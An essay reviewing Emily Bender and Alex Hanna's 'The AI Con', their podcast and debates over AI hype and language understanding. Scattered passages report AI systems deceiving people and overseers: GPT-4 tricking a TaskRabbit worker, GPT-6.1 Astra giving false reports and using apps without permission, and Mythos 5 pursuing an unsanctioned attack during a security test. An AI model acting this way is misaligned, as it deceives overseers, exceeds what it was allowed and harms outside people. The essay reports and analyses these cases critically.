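# Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con" and the criticism of AI hype

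## The authors, their podcast and their book

*The AI Con*, subtitled *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, is a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. It grew out of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, on which they read promotional writing about artificial intelligence (AI) aloud and mock it. By "AI hype" they mean claims that exaggerate what a system sold as AI can do, or how inevitable it is, in ways that benefit the people promoting it. They mean the word "con" literally. They argue that a few well-placed companies stand to get rich from other people's creative work, data and labour, while the public gets poor imitations of services it used to have.

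### The authors

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics. Her doctorate was in syntax and sociolinguistics. Her early projects, listed in *What we can do with what we know about how language works* (2024), were in grammar engineering, which means writing out a language's grammar precisely enough for a computer to run it. Around the end of 2016 she also began to study how language technology affects society, and she co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models.

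Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. She was previously a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team. She started out studying social media and social movements, and from about 2017 turned to the datasets used in machine learning and the people who assemble them.

Bender and Hanna met online in 2020. Hanna told Justin Hendrix in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023) that it began with the two of them joking on Twitter about something she had since forgotten. Bender then joined the weekly video meetings of a small research group, which led to two papers. Deb Raji led one, whose title comes from a Sesame Street story in which Grover visits a museum of everything and finds a door marked "everything else" that opens onto the real world. The story illustrates the paper's argument that no fixed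 set of test questions can measure ability in general. Amandalynne Paullada led the other, which surveys criticisms of how the field collects and uses data.

Much of Bender and Hanna's criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To build one, a developer takes a huge collection of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the program predict each token from the ones before it. The program gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. To produce text, the program draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. At this stage the model merely continues documents, and it may answer a question with more questions.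 So developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings of its answers. More recently they have also relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes the sequences that led to a correct result more probable. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what worked as well as what somebody was likely to write. When Bender explains LLMs to general audiences, as in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she describes only the first stage, a system for modelling which bits of words go with which others.

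### The podcast

The name comes from Mystery Science Theater 3000, a cult television show whose characters sit through terrible science-fiction films and talk over them. In April 2022 Bender and Hanna were discussing with Gebru and another colleague, Margaret Mitchell, how to answer hype that came at great length, and Mitchell suggested that format. A few months later Bender ran into a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, with an estimated reading time of an hour. She usually rebutted such things in writing and could not face it. She asked the group chat who was in. (Bender had never actually seen the television show. Hanna had, many times.)

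Bender and Hanna streamed the first session, *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 1*, on Twitch on 31 August 2022. They expected to need about an hour in all, but took three sessions and then kept going. On 31 May 2023, working with the radio producer Christie Taylor, they began releasing the recordings as a podcast. By the show's third anniversary, in September 2025, they had reached episode 63. Their targets have widened a good deal since the blog post. Episode 89, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, recorded on 16 November 2026 and released eight days later, covers a bill in Congress to speed up building permits and leading Democrats' interpretations of that month's elections, in which voters had rejected data centers.

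The episode of 7 April 2023, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, shows the method well, because the documents it discusses lead to one another through their footnotes. OpenAI had just released its model GPT-4 with a "system card", a document on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Hanna's former colleagues at Google had devised the "model card", which reports how well a system works for different groups of people, and she thinks OpenAI copied the model card's appearance without its substance. Bender adds that the company didn't describe the training data. Hanna estimates that about seventy of the roughly one hundred references are to OpenAI's own work, without peer review. She also finds a footnote in which OpenAI's writers concede that the word "hallucination" may wrongly suggest a mind, and notes that they use it anyway.

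OpenAI's writers worry about "inappropriate hedging", and Hanna's example is an evasive answer to the question of whether women should be allowed to vote. Bender, a linguist, explains that a person who hedges treats the question as open, and is publicly committed to that position even without stating it. Because a program can't be committed to anything, she wants the law to hold OpenAI responsible for what its model puts out.

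Bender reads the most famous passage in the document just as closely. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had looked at whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and newspapers reported that it had tricked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by pretending to have poor eyesight. Bender objects that a language model returns text in response to other text. OpenAI's description leaves out what the testers typed and who passed the messages on. This complaint about the write-up seems right to me, because a reader of that passage alone could not tell how much the testers had done themselves. The hosts had no way to judge whether the test itself was sound.

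In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 154-page paper, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 showed the beginnings of general intelligence. Bender makes two criticisms of it. The first concerns construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. She says nobody had shown that exams written for people tell us anything about a language model. The second concerns the paper's definition of intelligence, for which it cited a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists. Bender looked up the statement, hoping for a rebuttal of *The Bell Curve*, that year's notorious book on race and IQ, but found the signatories defending the claim that racial groups differ in average IQ. Hanna later told Hendrix that the paper's lead author got in touch and that the citation was removed. Bender declined to credit the show, since she had also complained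 about the citation on Twitter.

An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", but Bender points out that she and her co-authors had not been writing about such AI. The letter cited the "Sparks" paper and a report by OpenAI itself for its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

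This is useful work that few reporters were doing that week, but it has obvious gaps. Bender says on air that she has not read the whole "Sparks" paper and will not waste her time on the long stretches of GPT-4 output, which are the evidence Bubeck and colleagues offer. The hosts talk for a while about how smug Bubeck looks in his profile picture. After finding the 1994 statement, Bender remarks that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist", but one bad citation doesn't support a claim about a whole profession. Tracing a definition to an ugly source helps us judge the definition, but not what GPT-4 could do. The point about construct validity is relevant to what GPT-4 could do, but it only removes a reason to believe in the ability and gives no reason to think GPT-4 lacked it.

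Bender and Hanna were more thorough two years later with *Superagency*, an optimistic book by the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato. For *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'* (2025), both hosts listened to the whole book by text-to-speech, and Bender took fifteen pages of notes. In the acknowledgements, they found Hoffman thanking the heads of several of the companies whose products he praises. Their best catch is that Hoffman and Beato grant early on that LLMs have no grounded model of the world and are always just predicting the next token, then write the rest of the book as if they had never said it.

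### The book

Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on 13 May 2025, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain. The main text is just under 200 pages, followed by about sixty pages of endnotes, but it has no note numbers. Bender told Hendrix, in *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), that the editor wouldn't allow them, and that giving them up was the hardest part for her. She also said that on the podcast she and Hanna always have someone else's text to argue against, while in the book they had to build a case that stands by itself.

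Bender and Hanna open with a late 2023 forum on AI in Washington, the eighth in a series held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Those attending included prominent researchers and people from AI companies, civil rights groups and venture capital firms. Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of the probability that AI would end in catastrophe or turn out well. Estimates of doom reportedly ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard these numbers as fantasy presented as mathematics, and respond by describing people who have already suffered something like doom. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a facial recognition system matched his driver's licence to footage of another man. They held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar mistake.

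In the rest of the first chapter, Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term, sketch the history of the field, and collect cases of harm. In 2023, for example, the lawyer Steven Schwartz gave a court legal precedents that ChatGPT had made up. They see a common pattern in which someone oversells an automated system, people rely on it as if the claims were true, and someone is harmed.

Chapter 2 challenges the idea of thinking machines, and Chapter 3 is about work. Hanna says in the 2025 interview that AI won't take your job but will make it "shittier", because companies lay people off and hire them back as gig workers, or leave the remaining staff to supervise chatbots. John L. Walters, reviewing the book in *The ouroboros of hype* (2025), singles out its account of the hidden, badly paid labour that goes into the tools. Chapter 4 covers social services, including policing, housing,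 medicine and education. Bender and Hanna worry that governments will offer a chatbot to people who need a doctor, a teacher or a lawyer.

Chapter 5 covers art, journalism and science. Bender and Hanna argue that AI's promoters mistake science for a supply of ideas, when it is a community of people who read and criticise one another. Bender finds automatic literature reviews particularly infuriating, because the point of a review is to read the literature. Chapter 6 covers "boosters", who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who fear it will kill everyone. Bender told KQED that these are one position with a different twist at the end, because both sides believe powerful AI is imminent and inevitable. In chapter 7, the authors call for resistance and list questions to ask when somebody proposes to bring AI into your life.

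### Ridicule and its critics

Bender and Hanna call their manner "ridicule as praxis", praxis being theory put into action. They argued in This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025) that hype makes a technology look like more than it is, so it helps to say that the emperor has no clothes and that the output is "mid". Solemn criticism can add to the awe. They also have a more personal reason for joking, since they get a lot of abuse for this work and write that joking about it with friends kept them going. Hanna told Hendrix that legions of people already celebrate these technologies, and that she does not owe the technologies praise before she criticises them.

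Several reviewers liked the tone. Walters, who edits the design magazine *Eye*, thought the book was often funny and recommended it to general readers without hesitation. The interviewer at Voices of VR found the mockery playful and the scholarship rigorous. *Publishers Weekly*'s reviewer was favourable too, but felt the narrative sometimes came close to an "undigested series of anecdotes".

Jerry Lawson, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, did not enjoy *The AI Con*. In LLRX's *Book Review* (2025), he grants that Bender and Hanna identify real problems, including energy use and shifting benchmarks, and that they write well about the biases that produce hype. But he thinks they often put snark ahead of substance. He says "mathy maths", one of their substitutes for "AI", sounds like something a frustrated schoolchild would invent. He prefers *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and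 Sayash Kapoor, which came out about seven months earlier. He says Narayanan and Kapoor have stronger technical backgrounds and admit at the outset that generative AI is already useful.

Lawson is least convincing when he accuses Bender and Hanna of claiming that AI is always worthless. Their first chapter says that some machine learning deserves its place among everyday tools, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to look at. But neither example is a chatbot, and Lawson has a point about generative AI. He describes an interview in which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz said that ChatGPT had helped him get more out of a short stay in Paris. Bender and Hanna told Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, that he should have looked at French newspapers and asked people there.

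Lawson's most damaging example is about sourcing. On page 97, Bender and Hanna quote an unnamed Wharton professor who thinks AI could be a great opportunity for equity in education, and they dismiss the idea based on what "we know" from the history of educational technology. The professor is Ethan Mollick, who had published a bestselling book partly about using AI in his own classroom. Lawson does not mention the endnotes, which contain the book's sources, so the omission may be less complete than he suggests. Still, someone reading the page would not learn that Mollick had tried what he was recommending, which reflects poorly on authors who tell everyone to check the footnotes.

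I put less weight on the name-calling than Lawson does, because a sound argument can include a rude phrase. The bigger problem is how the hosts choose what to ridicule. They open every episode by promising to find the worst of AI hype, and anyone who looks for the worst will find it. Listeners seldom hear how the most careful claims about AI would hold up under the same treatment.

Lawson also complains that Bender and Hanna conflate older predictive systems with LLMs. They would reply that the label "AI" causes the confusion and that they are separating the technologies. The first chapter does sort them into different kinds of automation. But its list of harms includes a Facebook mistranslation, a Tesla crash, a chatbot's invented court cases and the formula that set British students' exam grades in 2020, which no company was selling as a thinking machine.

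## The argument that "AI" is a marketing term

Bender and Hanna argue that people who build or sell a technology call it "AI" when they stand to profit from others believing it resembles a human. Nobody sells calculators as AI, although calculators are far better than people at arithmetic. Bender makes the case at more length in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which begins with the origin of the name.

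### The name and its history

The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted funding for a two-month project at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, where they would work on programming languages, computational complexity, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Bender thinks McCarthy needed a label that would cover all these problems and appeal to a funder. He also wanted to keep his distance from Norbert Wiener, who led the neighbouring field of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines. The proposal relied on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that by calling this a conjecture, McCarthy and his colleagues avoided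 having to support it.

But funders pay for research partly to find out whether conjectures are true. And a name's origin doesn't determine what it refers to now. The mathematician Richard Bellman said he picked the name "dynamic programming" partly to get his work past a defence secretary who hated research, but the name refers to a well-defined technique.

The label's later history is better evidence that "AI" is a marketing term. Bender and Hanna point out that during the last "AI winter", when funders had lost interest, companies sold speech synthesis, automatic transcription and machine translation without calling them AI. In the 2010s deep learning (the training of large neural networks) became practical, investors arrived, and the label came back. This pattern makes it reasonable to suspect that the name helps companies sell their products. Many people in the field also dislike the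 term. Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, cites the complaints of the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and remarks that such frustration has done little to displace it.

### One label, many systems

Bender then argues that "AI" has never named one coherent technology. She lists programs now sold under that name, such as those that predict protein shapes, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and produce text. She also includes programs that can supposedly tell from a photograph whether somebody is a criminal, which she regards as modern physiognomy.

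Bender then argues that grouping these systems together as "AI" is part of the sales pitch. The systems that fold proteins, play chess and hold conversations are separate and, she says, "all purpose-built", but the shared name makes them look like one thing that can learn any task. In the book, Bender and Hanna apply this argument to government. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer questions on any topic may be more willing to let "AI" decide who gets social benefits, even though the benefits program may have nothing in common with the chatbot.

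The warning about borrowed credit is sound, because a program that predicts protein structures well gives us no reason to trust one that claims to detect criminality from faces. But an umbrella term can mislead in this way and still be useful. "Medicine" covers aspirin, surgery and psychotherapy, and a health minister needs the word even though a trial of aspirin shows nothing about surgery. Bender needs an umbrella term too, and in lecture slides uses "AI" both for the collection of products sold under that name and for the ideology that automating "intelligence" is possible and valuable (Bender, 2026).

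She also overstates how unrelated the systems are. Most current ones rely on a method her own article describes, in which an algorithm extracts patterns from training data and applies them to new inputs. Better ways of training neural networks improved image recognition, speech recognition, translation, computer Go and protein prediction within about a decade. People had a technical reason to group these things together as well as a commercial one.

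The argument fails where it says the systems are "all purpose-built". Bender distinguishes three meanings of "general". A system can be general because it works on new data. An algorithm can be general because developers can train it on different data for different tasks, though each resulting system is specialised. Or researchers can aim for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person does, an aim she thinks has led to bad science. A modern LLM doesn't fit any of these well, because it is one trained system that does many tasks, and the user switches between them by typing a different request. The 2020 paper that Bender cites for LLMs, by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, was about this ability. They got a single model to translate, answer questions and do arithmetic by putting instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without retraining it. By 2026 one product can translate a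 letter, write a program and describe a photograph, all of which once took separate systems.

So when the same model does two tasks, its success at one can be evidence about the other, though how strong that evidence is depends on how capable these models are. Buyers still have reason to ask what a product automates and whether anyone has tested it on that job, because a general model can be good at contracts and bad at benefit claims. But Bender can't infer from the vagueness of the word "AI" that no single system has the breadth its sellers advertise.

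### Changing the words

Bender and Hanna prefer to say "automation" and to name the task. They like to call chatbots "text extruding machines", and they offer joke names for AI in general, such as SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences). Bender and Nanna Inie, who works on how people interact with computers, make a more serious proposal in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They object to anthropomorphism, meaning words that imply a mind. They borrow the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it to mock researchers in 1976. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND has begged the question, and that he should call it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that it understands.

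Bender and Inie want writers to drop verbs of thought ("recognize") and communication ("told", "lied"), and to stop making the system the subject of sentences about what people do with it. They would say what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", and ask who is using it to do what. In a June 2026 follow-up in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter, they suggested building the habit by first noticing the loaded word and finding a substitute. The blog onfocus (2026) quotes their objection to "tutor" and "co-creator", which they call overclaims because such words describe a product as doing a person's job. They recommend describing algorithms as tools or products that people use. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, calls them "products" because companies sell them for profit.

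A real headline shows what the advice can do. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (the headline continues "without permission"), summarised newspaper reports of what had gone wrong. Following Bender and Inie, an editor might write:

> OpenAI won't sell GPT-6.1 Astra, a program for completing customers' computer tasks unattended, after company tests found false reports and unauthorised use of apps, Wall Street Journal says

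This is twice as long but better, because the reader learns what the product was for and who would have used it. The reader also learns that the evidence is a newspaper's account of tests the company ran on its own product.

"False reports" loses information, though, because it could mean ordinary errors, whereas Gangwar's summary is that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. A customer would want to know which it was, because random errors call for different precautions than falsehoods that keep testers from seeing a broken rule. A careful writer can describe that pattern without the word "lied", but doing so takes still more words. The question of who used the system to do what is harder to apply here. According to the reports, nobody used GPT-6.1 Astra to open those apps, so rewriting the sentence with a person as its subject would make it false. Bender and Inie's grammar works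 well for a tool that does what its user directs, but badly for a program that takes many steps alone and does something its user didn't ask for.

Bender also helped test whether the words make much difference to readers. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products and wrote two short pitches for each product, one of which used anthropomorphic language. They showed 954 people one pair at a time, with one product described each way, and asked which they would be more likely to trust. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the anthropomorphized product. But pitches that portrayed the product as thinking had an advantage in the first of the two studies, where participants picked those products for their own use 363 times out of 642, or about 57 percent. The type of product also seemed to matter.

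This doesn't rule out a slow effect from years of headlines, since participants read only a few dozen words about things that don't exist. But it is awkward for Bender and Inie, who went on to state as fact in 2026 that such language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Accuracy is a better reason to use plain words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, recommends "generates" over "thinks" and "error" over "hallucination" on those grounds. It adds that a system with a plainly non-human interface can still discriminate or spy on people, which changing the vocabulary won't fix.

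### What the marketing is for

Bender and Hanna's larger claim is that AI hype gives a few firms money and the power to decide how the technology develops, while the institutions that give in to it end up with the poorer services and worse jobs the book describes. They think the hype works through the fear of missing out. Managers hear that competitors will win unless their company adopts AI at once, and teachers hear that students will be unprepared for work. Bender and Hanna see the same pattern at the start of the field, when its founders courted the Pentagon by invoking the race with the Soviets and by arguing that people weren't so complicated. Minsky wrote in 1956 that human beings were instances of "very complicated machines".

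Their hero from that period is Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum was shocked by how readily people believed it was doing more than that, and he spent the rest of his life criticising AI. Bender and Hanna describe their book as an attempt to continue his criticism against richer opponents.

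Bender and Hanna use the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike to show how the economics work. Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio could generate a draft by machine and hire a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. They point out that the changes might be so extensive that the script was effectively new. The Los Angeles Times' *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023) reported during the strike that this worry was one of its causes. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*, the issue went from obscurity to a rallying cry within months, and the writers won protections. Under the new contract, AI output doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't use it to cut a writer's fee.

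The writers' strike is a good example because the threat to their pay didn't depend on how well the machine wrote. A poor draft would have lowered the fee just as well as a good one. The writers stopped work until they had terms they could accept, and they didn't have to persuade the studios that AI was overrated.

Bender and Hanna put a lot of faith in collective bargaining and in refusal, which means declining to use or deploy a system, alone or with others. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of the book's last chapter, describes how they move from recognising hype to regulation and then to resistance. Their Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter has since covered a 24-hour walkout at the news organisation ProPublica, whose management wouldn't rule out layoffs related to AI. The newsletter has also urged patients not to let doctors record them for automatic note-taking. The show notes for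 Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) list New York City's ban on AI in schools as a "palate cleanser".

By August 2026, Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney were writing in the *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* newsletter that talk of "ethical" or "responsible" use was an untenable middle ground. That is hard to reconcile with the book's first chapter, which accepts well-tested tools for narrow jobs. If some automation is acceptable, somebody has to work out which, and that is a discussion of responsible use even if they call it something else.

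In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green of the University of Michigan go further in separating the politics from the facts. They argue that most critics treat hype as a set of inaccurate claims and prescribe better education about AI. They think hype is a problem because it entrenches the industry by concentrating money and power, spreading AI through one sector after another, and leaving the public with no say over where the technology goes. They recommend contestation, by which they mean attacking the promoters' legitimacy and building collective power to pursue alternatives.

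Bender and Hanna belong to both camps, since they want to teach people to spot false claims and also want workers to organise. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green expose a weakness in the first aim, because a company could describe its product accurately and still use it to cut wages. An argument that rests on AI not working also fails once AI works. But accuracy matters more to contestation than Chowdhary, Zhang and Green allow. A union that wrongly believes a program can't do its members' jobs will bargain about quality control when it should be bargaining about layoffs and retraining. A town deciding whether to accept a chatbot in place of a nurse needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

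### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna also apply the marketing argument to the doomers, who they say share the boosters' belief in powerful, inevitable AI. They argue that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product and draw attention away from harms that are already happening. They call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" and perhaps nonexistent.

They tried this on "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and by the end of 2027 its systems surpass people at everything. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, call it science fiction and say they would rather ridicule its premises than debate them. Some of the ridicule is effective. Hanna, who has studied social movements, laughs at the forecast of a 10,000-person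 protest against AI in Washington, which would be small by the city's standards, and she thinks people march about jobs and the economy. A listener noticed that the word "union" never appears in the scenario.

Bender also criticizes a footnote in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that readers may replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". She replies that the difference matters because people who know that a text is synthetic will read it differently. That is true of readers, but the scenario is mostly about programs that write and run code, and a destructive command does the same damage whether or not the program understands it.

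The charge of inevitability fits the boosters better than the doomers. "AI 2027" has two endings, and in one of them people slow down. The 2023 open letter asked companies to pause training, which suggests its signers thought AI development could be stopped. Warnings about catastrophe also don't always distract from the power of rich companies. In May 2026 Hanna and Bender devoted an episode to a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, and Hanna said it was disappointing to see him sink deeper into "the doomer space". But in the clip they played, Sanders raises both worries when he complains that the richest and most powerful people in the world are building "a runaway train with no brakes".

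Some of the evidence now comes from people with nothing to sell. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack that affected real people and organisations during a security test. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately made the test permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

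Bender and Hanna had already responded to earlier reports of this kind. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list from mid-September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue" as a response to the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". They also point to an interview in which Heidy Khlaaf criticises the "purposely vague language" around Anthropic's Mythos. They treated OpenAI's announcement that its products had caused a "cyber incident" as something its chief executive, Sam Altman, was using to promote the idea that the singularity had arrived.

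Bender and Hanna's suspicion is reasonable when a company describes its own product and nobody else can check. They are also right that people choose the test conditions and should answer for the results. But whoever is to blame, someone deciding whether to give a program access to a company's systems needs to know that it may attack outsiders without being asked. The evidence for the full scenario can fairly be called "thin", since one incident under loose conditions is a long way from human extinction. It is wrong to call it "nonexistent", because a system taking harmful action that its operators never sanctioned is one of the steps the doomers predicted.

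OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder still to explain as marketing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed safety was the reason. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", reported that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. As Gangwar notes, the model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. A company can boast that a product is too powerful to release, but it is much less flattering to admit that a product meant to work on its own deceives the people overseeing it.

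OpenAI's loss was limited, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that September and still had a new flagship to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "AI #195", recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A reputation for caution also has some value. Still, if the marketing explanation were right, OpenAI would have delayed its best product and told business customers that the product couldn't be trusted, in the hope that this would make them want the next one.

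## The argument that language models are overhyped

Bender and Hanna argue that large language models understand nothing, can't do what companies promise, and are of little use to most people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a program could be useful without understanding language, or could prove theorems and still be a poor assistant to an accountant.

### Whether the models understand

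Bender's argument about understanding predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (short for natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind, so *i* involves the world outside language. Text contains only the *e*'s, and Bender and Koller think nobody could recover the *i*'s from those alone.

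They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict what B will reply. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

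O handles small talk well, because those messages have a mainly social purpose and only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions, and asks how B got on with building it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build one. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means. A would discover the deception at this point, but the bear eats her before she can.

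Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals". None of the five continuations they printed gave eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM".

It follows almost directly from the story's set-up that O doesn't know what a coconut is. Bender and Koller also use the story to make a prediction about behaviour, that O will eventually give itself away. They reason that people keep saying new things, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies, and they insist that more text wouldn't help.

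"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, predicted that a system trained only on text would fail at arithmetic and at advising someone attacked by a bear. The prediction was mostly wrong. Some weeks before Bender and Koller presented the paper, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A system that has learned how addition works doesn't need to memorise every sum, and it can likewise handle much of conversation without memorising every reply.

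Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They noted that some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with nothing linking them, and that such programs would seem to contradict their argument if they became accurate enough. They suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That preserves their claim about understanding, but we can then no longer use the claim to predict what a program will fail to do.

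*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) examines A's side of the conversation more closely. When people talk, they rely on common ground and keep guessing what the other person believes and wants. When they read a stranger's book, they form a rough picture of the author in the same way. They also do this with synthetic text (Bender and Hanna's term for what an LLM produces), although there is no person behind it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues conclude that the reader supplies the coherence. They write that the model joins word sequences according to probability "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

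"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that fluent text can hide its errors. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because software had mistranslated his Facebook post from Arabic into Hebrew, turning "good morning" into "attack them". The officers read the software's error as something a person had meant.

The claim that readers see a mind behind fluent text is convincing, and people reacted in much the same way to the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. But if any fluent text gives this impression, the impression isn't evidence either way about what is inside the program. Bender, Gebru and colleagues go further and say the text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". They infer this from the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

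Piantadosi and Hill reject that inference in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They favour conceptual role theory, on which a word's meaning comes mostly from how a concept relates to other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants use for their post. It is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" therefore has part of the meaning, even if it has never seen a stamp.

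Piantadosi and Hill somewhat unfairly accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing. Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend, and they allow intentions about bank accounts and imaginary worlds, so their definition covers a word like "justice". Piantadosi and Hill have a stronger argument that nobody can tell what concepts a system has from its training data. A physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them. Similarly, human concepts produced the text that models are trained on, so a learner might recover something of those concepts from it. Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has done so.

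Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text learned much about which colours are close to each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers Bender and Koller's octopus argument with experiments that map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images. Given a few matched pairs to start from, the mapping also works for other concepts. An octopus that had seen a handful of labelled objects might then be able to pick out the coconut. It would still need those objects, so Bender and Koller are partly right, though much less so than their story suggests.

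Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the narrower claim that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. In their example, a logic student, Luke, reads a sentence that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but his message is still about Peano, and false, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. A language model gets its words from the same people Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that this is enough for its words to refer, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

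Specialists disagree about whether language models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model could, in some non-trivial sense, understand language from text alone. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "no actual language understanding is taking place".

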